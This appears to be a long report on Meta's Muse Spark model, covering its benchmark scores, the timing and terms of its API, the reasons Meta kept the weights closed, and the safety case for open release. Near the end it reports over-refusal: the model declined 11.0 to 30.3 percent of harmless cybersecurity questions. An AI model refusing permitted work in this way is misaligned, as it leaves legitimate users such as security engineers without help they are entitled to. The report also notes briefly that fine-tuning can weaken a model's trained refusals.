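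Meta compared Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.2. The table shows some of Meta's April 2026 figures, as VentureBeat reported them, beside the best rival score.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Answers to difficult health questions | 42.8 | 40.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts and figures | 86.4 | 82.8 (GPT-5.4) |
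| MMMU Pro | University-level problems with images | 80.4 | 83.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 89.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 77.4 | 80.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Working out the rule behind a new puzzle | 42.5 | 76.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Meta's method was mostly fair to its rivals. For each rival model, it reported the higher of the company's published score and the score from Meta's own test, and it set every model to its highest reasoning effort. But Meta admitted that when it had to run rivals through agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, it used its own tools, which may not have suited them. This makes Muse Spark's narrow win on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, less convincing. It scored 74.8 percent, against 73.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

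Muse Spark trailed its three leading rivals slightly on GPQA Diamond. They scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent, and the test has only 198 questions, so Muse Spark got about six to ten more of them wrong. On the health benchmark, it scored well above Gemini (20.6 percent) and Claude (14.8 percent) and slightly above GPT-5.4, but still earned less than half of the available marks. Meta had worked to improve the model's health performance, with more than 1,000 physicians helping to prepare the training data.

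Muse Spark's worst result was on ARC-AGI-2. Meta used the test's 120 public puzzles and allowed two attempts at each. If using public puzzles affected the score, it probably raised it, because copies may end up in training data. The Next Web wrote that Muse Spark got this score in Contemplating mode and concluded that parallel agents had not closed the gap. However, Meta's methodology does not list ARC-AGI-2 among the tests it ran in that mode, so the score probably came from a single agent.

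The result Meta promoted most was Muse Spark's 58 percent in Contemplating mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The Decoder reports 50.2 percent for the same mode without tools, so the 58 percent presumably includes web browsing and code. Meta was right to compare these results with those of Gemini Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro, which also use extra computing on each answer. In its ordinary mode without tools, Muse Spark scored 42.8 percent.

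After Llama 4, Meta's own benchmark scores needed independent checking. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Muse Spark with early access from Meta. It measured 39.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a little below Meta's figure and behind Gemini (44.7) and GPT-5.4 (41.6). Its result on MMMU Pro was within a fraction of a point of Meta's. This is decent evidence that Meta had not inflated its scores this time. It is weaker than the check on Llama 4, though, because outsiders didn't have the weights and had to trust that Meta was giving testers the same model as the public.

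Muse Spark scored 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Llama 4 Maverick, scored on the same version of the index, got 18, so the improvement was very large. Several reports compared the two scores, and The Decoder wrote incorrectly that Maverick had scored 18 when it launched. It had scored about 50 at launch, on an older and easier version of the index.

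Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and 120 million for GPT-5.4. VentureBeat concluded that it used less than half the thinking of its closest competitors, but Gemini used 57 million tokens and scored higher.

Muse Spark was weak at coding and agentic work, as Meta acknowledged in its technical post and in remarks to Axios. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, ten points below GPT-5.4. On GDPval-AA, which gives models chess-style ratings for their work on office tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. On the usual chess scale, that gap means judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times out of five. Meta's safety report includes a similar result from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 100 is the best human result. Muse Spark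 averaged 64.8, and its three main rivals scored between 74 and 79.

Among models the public could use, Muse Spark was near enough to the top to count as a frontier model for answering questions and interpreting images, but not for coding or long tasks. That same week, Anthropic described Mythos, a stronger model that it gave only to a handful of companies for cybersecurity work.

These results were soon out of date. On July 9 Meta released version 1.1, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* as a major improvement in coding and in using tools and computers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* calls the April model "Muse Spark 1.0". Artificial Analysis had revised its index again by then, and in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) it gave the April model 43, the new version 51 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, 60. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that version 1.3 had taken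 first place on a test of agents doing banking tasks. A later edition of the index, which the firm describes on its *Muse Spark* page, omits GPQA Diamond.

### What Meta said about open versions

Near the end of its product post, after announcing the API preview, Meta wrote that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". It didn't mention open-sourcing in its technical post. Zuckerberg sounded more definite on Threads, where he said the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Wang wrote on X that there were "plans to open-source future versions".

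The three statements ranged from a hope to a firmer plan, and they also covered different things. Meta's post and Wang's referred to later versions of Muse Spark, while Zuckerberg's words could also describe a separate, smaller model. Meta later released both a version of Muse Spark, called Muse Spark Open, and a smaller model, called Muse Glimmer. In April, though, developers had no date, size or licence to plan around, and none of the three statements included an offer to release the weights of the model Meta had just launched.

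VentureBeat asked Meta whether it had stopped developing Llama. A spokesperson replied that "our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source", but did not say whether there would be new ones.

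## Who could use Muse Spark through the API, and when?

Most outside developers could not build on Muse Spark for its first three months. Meta opened a trial of the API to a few chosen partners in April 2026. It began selling access on July 9, when it released version 1.1.

### The private preview

Meta offered the preview to "select partners" in its product post and called them "select users" in its technical post (Meta, 2026). The product post did not include partners' names, a price, or a way to apply. Dora (2026), writing on the blog of WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, looked for API documentation on launch day and three days later and found none. The terms of service for the public API are dated July 8.

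In July, Quartz (2026) named three early-access partners, Replit, Cline and Box. Replit and Cline make coding tools, and Box stores and manages documents for companies. Executives from all three praised the model in Meta's launch post for the public API. The companies may have joined the preview well after April.

Kahn wrote in Fortune that the preview made Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Anyone could chat with Muse Spark for free in Meta's own products, but Kahn was writing about its use outside them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also kept the weights of their leading models private, but a developer could open an account and pay to build on the models they sold. Meta offered neither the weights nor a way to buy access. Kahn's comparison holds for the models that rivals had on sale, but not for Mythos, which Anthropic also restricted.

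The table compares the ways of using Meta's models, with the dates for the Muse family.

| Access | What a developer can do | What Meta controls or can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app and website (April 8) | Type in questions and judge the answers by hand | The model version, the features and how much each person may use |
| Private preview (April 8) | Connect their own software to the model, if Meta has selected them | Who gets in, on what terms and for how long |
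| Public API (July 9, at first only in the US) | Build and sell products that send requests to the model | Prices, permitted countries and request limits; Meta can also change the model or cut off a customer |
| Downloadable weights (Muse Glimmer in August, Muse Spark Open on October 15) | Run the model on their own computers, inspect it and modify it | The licence conditions and whether to publish the next version; Meta cannot alter a saved copy |

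### Why the public API was late

Two days after the launch, Wang wrote on X that the API would be "coming soon". Meta had still not released it by June 3, when the Wall Street Journal reported on the delays. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s New AI Model in Limbo 2 Months After Release Pledge*, the Journal's unnamed sources said Meta had first planned to release the API at about the same time as the model. Testing then exposed bugs, and Meta found that it needed new infrastructure. The release slipped to May and then to June.

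Meta did not dispute the delay. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing the API with some early partners and looked forward to releasing it that month. This is consistent with the Journal's report that no date was set, since Meta may have had a month in mind but not a day.

The other articles from that week all trace back to the Journal, so they count as one report, though they differ on what it contained. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* says that neither Meta nor the Journal's sources gave a reason for the delay, while PYMNTS and the Miami Herald both cite bugs and infrastructure. The Next Web may have relied on Reuters' short summary, which omits the causes. PYMNTS also wrongly says that Meta had "no plans" to release the model, then reports a few paragraphs later that Meta planned to release the API in June.

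The Miami Herald added that nobody had cited a safety hold or a performance problem. Bugs and missing infrastructure are believable causes for a company that, according to Quartz, had never charged businesses for access to an AI model. A paid service needs reliable billing and enough computing power to meet demand that is hard to predict. Still, the explanation comes from unnamed sources, and Meta's spokesperson did not confirm it.

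Meta missed the June target as well, by nine days.

### The Llama API preview of 2025

Meta had already offered a limited API in 2025, when it opened a preview of the Llama API, which let developers use Llama models running on Meta's computers. Meta's documentation page *Rate limits* lists a limit of 10 requests a minute per team for Llama 4 Maverick. If 200 doctors at a hospital shared that limit and all requested a discharge summary at the end of a shift, the last of them would wait about 20 minutes.

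A hospital that found this too slow could download Llama 4 Maverick or rent it from another host. In April 2026, a hospital that Meta had not selected for the Muse Spark preview had no such alternative, because Meta's API was the only way to access the model.

### What Meta began selling on July 9

The new service, the Meta Model API, opened as a public preview with Muse Spark 1.1. The launch post, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), lists the price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The tokens the model uses to reason are billed as output.

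For example, a discharge summary might need 6,000 tokens of doctors' notes, 1,500 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of finished text. The input would cost 0.75 cents and the output 0.85 cents, or 1.6 cents in total. The $20 credit that Meta gave each new account would pay for 1,250 summaries.

Zuckerberg put the price of Muse Spark 1.1 at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. That depends on which models count as comparable. Varghese and Paul of Reuters found that it cost more than OpenAI's entry-level GPT-5 mini and less than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one OpenAI model of similar intelligence, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost less to run. In *Why Meta is selling AI models now*, Heath (2026) reported that Wang described the API as a real business rather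 than a learning exercise.

The API accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so developers switching from either company could often keep their existing code and change only the web address, access key and model name. One request could contain up to 1,048,576 tokens, four times the limit in April, and Meta's documentation lists a maximum answer length of 131,072 tokens.

Only developers in the United States could use the preview at first. De Paola and colleagues called it "self-serve", but Quartz reported that developers other than the early partners had to join a waitlist. Meta may have let anyone sign up and then admitted people in batches. Meta also kept the model off outside platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account. In *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Weiss (2026) noted that Meta had not said when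 the preview would become a full release.

### The terms of the API

Meta adapted the contract from its Llama API terms. *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that Meta dropped the 700-million-user limit and the ban on multimodal use in the EU. Meta also removed the passages on fine-tuning, which left developers unsure whether they could still train a model on their own examples.

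As of July, Meta had opened the API preview only to developers in the United States, so ConductAtlas was premature in concluding that developers in the EU could now use multimodal models through the API. Customers also could not offer their own products in any country that Meta's geographic policy excluded.

The July terms, whose text ConductAtlas also recorded, gave Meta much more power than a Llama licence does. Meta could remove a model from the service, or limit, suspend or end a customer's access, at any time and without notice. With some exceptions, the terms capped Meta's liability at the greater of $1,000 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Customers could not use the model's answers to train a competing model without Meta's permission. Meta had lifted a similar ban for its downloadable models with Llama 3.1.

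Meta promised not to train its models on what paying customers sent, but it treated use through promotional credits as unpaid. It could train on that material, and it told customers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. A hospital therefore could not use its $20 in free credits to try the API on real patient notes. It would have to invent notes or pay from the beginning. Even if it paid, Meta could keep material for safety purposes and have people review how it was using the service.

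### Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code

On August 5 Meta released version 1.2 together with Muse Code, a coding agent that works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Meta also promised to publish this version's weights. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures work in a terminal, rose from 76.2 to 82.9 percent. The score on DeepSWE, another coding test, rose from 53.0 to 59.3 percent. Meta's documentation page *Models* describes the new version's performance as only "slightly higher".

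The standard price stayed the same, but developers could now pay much less on what Meta called the contributor tier if they let Meta train future models on their requests and the answers. LiteLLM makes software for connecting to AI models, and its *Day 0 support* gives the tier's prices for version 1.3 as 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. The discharge summary would cost a tenth of a cent instead of 1.6 cents. The contributor tier was limited to 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier.

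Under the new terms, customers were not to send confidential software code through the cheaper tier, and they had to accept that a model trained on their material might produce something similar or identical for someone else. The tier is therefore a poor fit for much commercial programming, which Muse Code was meant to attract, but it suits students and people whose code is already public.

Meta widened access further in the autumn. On September 2 it added version 1.3 to the API and Muse Code, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A later Meta product page, *Your next build starts with Muse*, advertises "expanded global access" and lists OpenRouter as a way to use the model, but still calls the service a public preview. ConductAtlas found that Meta added terms on October 2 for customers who reach its models through authorised cloud platforms.

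### Choosing a model in spring 2026

A company choosing a model normally tests several on its own work. The hospital might take 300 old cases with the patients' details removed, send them to each model automatically, and compare the summaries for accuracy, speed and cost. With Muse Spark, its staff could only have pasted the cases into Meta's website one at a time. That would have told them something about the quality of the answers, but nothing about the API's performance or cost.

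This was a small loss for most buyers, because Meta's rivals already sold stronger models, especially for coding. The hospital had more reason to be frustrated, because Muse Spark was strong on health questions.

The lack of a public price probably mattered more than the lack of access to the model. Low price was one of the main attractions of version 1.1, especially for companies that send millions of requests, but in spring nobody outside the preview could budget for Muse Spark. The sensible decision was to buy from a competitor or download another company's open-weight model. Postponing a project because Wang had said "soon" would have meant losing three months. A team that bought from a competitor in April could still try Muse Spark in July with small changes to its code, though it might have had to rewrite some of its instructions.

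Developers who waited for the public API never got the version Meta announced in April. The public API opened with version 1.1, and Meta's August list of available models does not include the April version. The selected partners may be the only outside developers who built anything with it.

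## Why did Meta keep the weights to itself?

Meta gave no reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights when it launched the model. The best-supported explanation, which comes mostly from unnamed employees, is that the leaders Zuckerberg brought in after Llama 4 preferred a closed model while Meta caught up with its rivals. Meta's executives have said far more on the record about what they wanted the model to do than about why outsiders couldn't download it.

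### What Meta said publicly

Meta described Muse Spark as purpose-built for its own products, according to Capacity's *Is Muse Spark Meta’s bid to justify AI costs amid ‘superintelligence’ race?* (2026). Wang's first post on X that day, which longform.social reproduces, was about the nine months his lab had spent rebuilding its infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines. He and Zuckerberg both said that open models would follow, so they evidently didn't object to open weights in principle. Neither explained what made this model different.

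Wang gave his first interview about Muse Spark on May 13, according to *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), from Core Memory, the podcast that interviewed him. He later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones. telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes the Bloomberg interview and presents those risks as the reason the model stayed closed. That makes safety, which the next section examines, the most direct reason to come from a Meta executive. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance in October, when Meta kept a stronger model called Muse Wonder proprietary.

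Zuckerberg did not explain the decision when he and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took questions from investors on April 29. He called the Muse release Meta's biggest milestone of the year so far, but neither he, Li, nor any of the nine analysts who asked questions mentioned open source or weights, according to the transcript, Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). On an earnings call fifteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had given Llama a whole section of his opening remarks, according to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). In October 2025, he mentioned it only once.

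### Selling access to the model

Bloomberg's sources said in December 2025 that Meta might close Avocado and sell access to it. Closing a model makes it easier to sell because the developer is then the only supplier. At Meta's July prices, the hospital's discharge summary cost 1.6 cents. Suppose the computing for it cost 0.8 cents. If the weights were public and the licence allowed it, Amazon or a small hosting firm could run the same model and charge one cent, and Meta would have to cut its price or lose the customer.

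Meta had reason to want new income. On the April call, it raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending, most of it for computing, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, about twice the forecast for 2025. Advertising brought in about 98 percent of first-quarter revenue, or $55.0 billion of $56.3 billion. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg what signs he was watching to make sure the spending would earn a healthy return.

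Zuckerberg answered that Meta had always built products for billions of people and made money from them once they reached that scale. He had no precise plan for how each product would grow. Later in the call he said that he was "not against having an API or coding tools", but that they were not Meta's primary focus. Li suggested that a future consumer agent might earn commissions or have a paid premium version. Neither presented selling access to Meta's models as the way to pay for the data centres.

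Meta's April release also fits badly with an urgent need for revenue. The company let consumers use Muse Spark for free and offered businesses no public API. It wasn't short of money either, with $12.4 billion in free cash flow left in the first quarter after capital spending. API sales would also have to be enormous to make much difference. Meta would need to sell 62.5 billion discharge summaries at 1.6 cents each to take in $1 billion, which is less than one percent of its planned capital spending for the year.

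Still, Meta intended to sell access. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, it had planned to open the API at about the time of the launch, so the API was delayed. *Life After Llama* interpreted the private preview as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By July Meta was charging for the model, and Wang was calling the API a real business.

Even so, Meta could have protected that business without withholding the weights from everyone. It could have published them under a licence that barred other companies from selling access, much as it had limited the first LLaMA to non-commercial research. Universities could then have studied the model while Meta kept the paying customers. Such a licence is hard to enforce once copies spread, as Meta learned from the LLaMA leak, but a large American cloud company probably wouldn't ignore it. The wish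 for revenue explains why Meta didn't use another Llama-style licence, but it is a weaker explanation for releasing no weights at all. In October Meta published the weights of a later version while it was still selling API access.

Constellation Research wrote in *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) that, for the time being, Meta earned money from AI through better products and advertising. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) also linked the proprietary model to Meta's advertising business. Statements on the April call support this link. Li reported that Meta AI sessions per user had grown by a double-digit percentage since Muse Spark's release, and Zuckerberg planned to use Muse models to improve recommendations and ads.

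But Meta gets those benefits from using the model, and it would still get them if a university or a hospital had a copy. It would lose something only if a competitor used the weights to build a product that drew people away from Meta's apps.

### Keeping Meta's work from rivals

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention. CNBC's unnamed sources said that some people at Meta were upset that R1 contained pieces of Llama's architecture, and that the episode strengthened the view inside the company that open source was risky and the strategy needed an overhaul.

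A model's architecture is the plan of the calculations it performs, including how many layers of calculation the text passes through and what each layer does. The weights are the numbers that training fills in. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, describes the 126 layers of the largest Llama 3 model. A competitor could code the same architecture from the paper without downloading any weights.

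The competitor would then have an untrained model full of random numbers. To train it, the competitor would still need trillions of words of text and a great deal of computing power. Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips to train that Llama model. Copying the architecture saves a company some experiments, because it knows the design works, but the company still has to pay for training. If it trains on different text, its model will also have different weights and behave differently.

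DeepSeek didn't need Llama's weights to borrow from its architecture. Meta had described the design in a research paper in February 2023, when it still restricted the weights to approved researchers. DeepSeek wrote in its January 2024 paper on its first general language model that the model's detailed design largely followed Llama's.

Several of the borrowed parts were not Meta's inventions anyway. Llama tracks word order with rotary position embedding, a method that researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published in 2021. Meta's LLaMA paper credited this and other components to earlier work.

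By 2025, Meta had at least as much to learn from DeepSeek's designs as DeepSeek had from Meta's. Unlike the Llama models of its time, R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Llama 3 used all its weights for every token. Meta adopted the technique in Llama 4, more than a year after DeepSeek had. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth named mixture of experts as one of the areas where Meta had fallen behind.

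DeepSeek did use Llama's weights when it fine-tuned two Llama models on R1's answers. It named one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence required the name to begin with "Llama". CNBC's sources may have had these models in mind, or they may simply have resented a competitor's success with a similar design. The grievance could have influenced Meta even if it was technically weak, but CNBC attributes it only to "some at Meta", and withholding Muse Spark's weights could not take back designs that Meta had been publishing since 2023.

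A better argument about copying concerns the new model rather than the old ones. The Next Web (2026) inferred on launch day that Meta wanted to keep its architectural innovations to itself while it tried to catch up with its rivals. Publishing the weights would have revealed Muse Spark's architecture, because people need to know a model's architecture to run it. A rival could also have fine-tuned Muse Spark for its own products, or used Muse Spark's full list of word probabilities to train another model.

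Keeping the weights private would have given Meta only partial protection. The weights would not have directly shown how Meta selected its data or adjusted the model during training, both of which also contributed to its claimed saving in compute. Anyone could also collect the model's written answers from meta.ai for free and train on them.

Evidence from people who knew the company's thinking supports the argument. Before the launch, unnamed sources told Axios that Meta wanted to keep some pieces of its new models proprietary. In August, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's essay on AI policy, that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

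In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had also expected leads to be short, but had concluded that Meta therefore gave up little by publishing its models. If Meta expects to be overtaken in two months whatever it does, it may as well share the model and gain from other people's improvements, unless it expects those two months to bring in users who stay. Keeping the model makes more sense for a company that is about to sell access and launch personal agents. But Zuckerberg was writing about competition between American and foreign laboratories, and he did not apply the point to Muse Spark.

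He also defended distillation in the same essay, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That makes it hard for him to object when rivals train on Meta's published work, but he can consistently withhold weights, which limits what rivals can observe.

Muse Spark was behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's models overall, but its weights could still have helped Meta's competitors. Those three companies would not have wanted the whole model, but they might have learned something from its efficiency. Developers further behind, including several Chinese ones, could have used all of it. This reason also fits the timing of the later release. Meta published the weights of a Muse Spark model in October, three days after it launched a stronger family, when it had less to lose by sharing them.

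### What Llama 4 had to do with it

Llama 4's poor reception was a "significant catalyst" in Zuckerberg's change of course, according to CNBC's sources. Meta has confirmed that it saw Llama 4 as a failure, but not that this led it to withhold the next model's weights. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that with Llama 4, Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had put all its promising ideas into Llama 3 and had unwittingly stopped the longer-term research that the next model needed.

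This could have weakened the case for openness. If developers prefer another company's model, they write fewer tools for Meta's, and Meta gains less by giving the weights away.

But that is a reason to build a better model, which Meta then did. Muse Spark was far stronger than Llama 4. If Meta had released the weights, it would have been one of the best open-weight models and might have won back many developers. DeepSeek had just shown how much attention a strong open model could bring to a company outside the leading group. Bosworth's explanation is about research planning, not licences. Llama 4's failure mattered mainly because it led Zuckerberg to replace the people in charge.

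### Wang and the new leaders

The New York Times in July 2025, Bloomberg in December, and CNBC all reported, citing unnamed sources, that the new leaders leaned towards closed models. CNBC reported that Meta's expensive new hires had questioned the open-source strategy and favoured a more powerful proprietary model. The reports may share some sources, but they span five months and agree on the main point, which makes this the best-documented of the proposed reasons.

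In August 2025, when Zuckerberg split Meta Superintelligence Labs into four units, the company was still debating whether to abandon open source, according to a Business Insider report cited in EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures*. Little is publicly known about who argued for what. LeCun was the best-known defender of open models, and his side lost influence during the autumn. In October Meta cut 600 jobs in the division, some of them in FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded, and CNBC's sources said the cuts played a key role in his decision to leave. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had already lost control of the generative AI group after Llama 4.

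The new leaders also worked more secretively. Meta's employees had long shared their work on an internal social network called Workplace. Members of TBD Lab, which built Muse Spark, were not on it, according to CNBC, and the group operated like a separate start-up near Zuckerberg's office. Given how little the team shared with colleagues, it seems unlikely that it was eager to show its work to competitors, though this is only an inference.

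Axios's sources gave a different account in April, saying that Wang wanted to democratise access to AI. The two accounts may use "access" differently. Axios also reported that Meta believed it reached more people than its rivals by putting AI into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram for free. Someone who sees access that way can want the widest possible distribution and still keep the weights private. Zuckerberg argued in September that wide access makes AI safer, and The Next Web pointed out that Meta was providing that access through a product rather than downloadable weights.

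Wang's views mattered only as far as Zuckerberg shared or accepted them. Zuckerberg describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company" in his August essay. He had told Patel in 2024 that he might not give a model away if it became the product, and within weeks of hiring Wang he publicly warned that Meta must be careful about what it open-sourced. It is more likely that he chose people whose approach suited a change he was already considering than that Wang persuaded him to give up a belief in openness.

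Not all the turmoil at Meta was about openness. CNBC's sources described friction over software development, where the new leaders thought Meta's established tools and review process were too slow. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former employees and associates of Wang, mentions early research difficulties, office politics and criticism of Wang's experience. In March 2026 Meta created a separate engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth rather than Wang. Kahn noted that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang. None of this shows that anyone was still arguing about releasing the weights by the spring.

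### A model for Meta's own apps

Kahn called Muse Spark "primarily an in-house tool", which matches Meta's description. According to Ars Technica, the model was to draw on posts from Instagram, Facebook and Threads, much as xAI's Grok draws on posts from X. On the April call, Zuckerberg argued that AI agents improve when one company designs the whole system together, from the data centres to the model to the app. He said that before Muse Spark, Meta's product teams had been building prototypes with the company's older models or other companies' APIs.

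Bosworth gave Kantrowitz two further reasons for Meta to have its own model. Meta would not depend on a supplier, and it could bargain for better prices when it rented models from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, because it could go back to its own if a supplier charged too much.

These are good reasons to build a model, but they would still apply if Meta had published the weights. Meta had already run the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram on Llama models, which anyone who accepted the licence could download. Publishing the weights also would not necessarily have given away Meta's most valuable data. If the assistant looks up Instagram posts when someone asks a question, those posts stay on Meta's servers, and a company that downloaded the model would not have access to them.

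Bosworth's other remarks favour openness. He said that "the model itself isn't the value" and that consumers would soon stop caring which model they were using. On that view, Meta's advantage lies in its products and its billions of users, and releasing the weights would not give those away. Zuckerberg had made much the same argument in 2024 for giving Llama away.

Meta's focus on its own apps explains why an open release was a low priority. Teams trying to get a new model into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and several kinds of glasses within weeks have little time for outside developers.

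### Was the new lab ready for an open release?

Zuckerberg hinted at a more practical explanation in his August 2026 essay. He wrote that "now that" Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running, Meta would soon resume releasing some open-source models. The wording suggests the lab had needed time to get established first.

For a proper open release, the developer has to write a licence and documentation as well as upload the files, and outside programmers need code that can run the model. Muse Spark had a new architecture, so tools made for Llama would probably have needed changes. Meta also knew the risk of rushing, since it had blamed some of Llama 4's uneven results on poor set-up by hosting services.

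The late safety report and the delayed API also suggest that the lab was under strain. On the April call, Zuckerberg boasted that no other lab had produced a strong model so soon after its founding. A lab in such a hurry might well put off work that its own products didn't need.

Yet Meta had almost 78,000 employees and three years' experience of releasing Llama models. Publishing weights is also easier in some ways than running an API, because other people supply the computers. If time had been the only problem, Meta could have announced in April that the weights would follow in the summer, but it made no such promise.

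Zuckerberg wrote that sentence four months later, in an essay that praises open source, and it describes the order of events more clearly than their cause. The young lab's limited capacity helps explain why Meta released no open Muse model until Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and no Muse Spark weights until October. It can't explain why senior members of the lab were already discussing a closed model in July 2025, when the lab was weeks old and nobody could have known how busy it would be the following April.

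## Did safety require keeping the weights closed?

When Meta tested Muse Spark, it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help people make chemical or biological weapons. That was a good reason not to publish the weights in April. But Meta did not test what people could do with the weights, and there is little evidence that safety was its main motive for withholding them.

### Why a model can be safe to host but not to publish

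Two US senators noted in 2023 that a developer can update a model it hosts when people abuse it, but can't change the copies that people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI policy, stresses that nobody can recall a model after its release. For example, the software company Unsloth keeps *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted copy of the October model, on Hugging Face. If Meta deleted its own files, that copy and the copies on private computers would remain.

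Hosted models also have protections that are separate from the weights. One filter may block a dangerous question, another may check the answer before the user sees it, and monitoring software may flag someone who keeps trying. The developer cannot monitor people who download the weights, and those people can switch off any filters that come with the model.

The developer can also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so downloaded copies keep the refusals, but more training can weaken them. Someone with bad intentions can fine-tune the model to change what it refuses, just as a hospital can fine-tune it to write in the hospital's style. This takes some skill and computing power, though far less than building a model from scratch.

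A model may therefore be safe to host but unsafe to publish, depending on what it can do once the safeguards are gone. If the model contains little information that would help an attacker, weak refusals do little harm.

### The case for publishing anyway

Meta had argued since Llama 2 that outside developers would quickly find a published model's faults. Its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still lists independent inspection among the benefits of open release.

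Open weights can also help defenders, because a developer's safeguards block some legitimate work. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Muse Spark refused 11.0 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions on its own and 30.3 percent in Meta AI's Instant mode, which adds safeguards. A security engineer with the weights could run the model without the added safeguards.

Zuckerberg's September 2026 argument for wide access also favours open weights. The Next Web reported that he was "much more worried about a small number of labs or people having control" of very capable AI. Meta kept that control over Muse Spark by hosting the model instead of releasing its weights.

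Supporters of open release also argue that a model should be judged by the risk it adds, which is small if people can already download an equally dangerous one. Meta published some evidence on this point, comparing Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that hold would-be attackers back.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
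| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark beat all three comparison models only on chemical threats. Model A matched it on carrying out an attack and did slightly better on biological threats, so publishing Muse Spark would have given attackers less new help than its scores alone suggest. The scores of zero are harder to interpret, because a model may score zero by refusing to answer.

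A weakness of the added-risk argument is that if every developer compares its model only with the best one already published, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising.

*Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, and Meta applied its own to Muse Spark. The paper proposed tiers of openness based on how safe the developer can show the model to be.

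### Meta's rules for open release

Meta's framework, dated April 7, 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating is high if deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group with little training to make a known weapon. A critical rating covers worse cases, such as a model that is dangerous even during development. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

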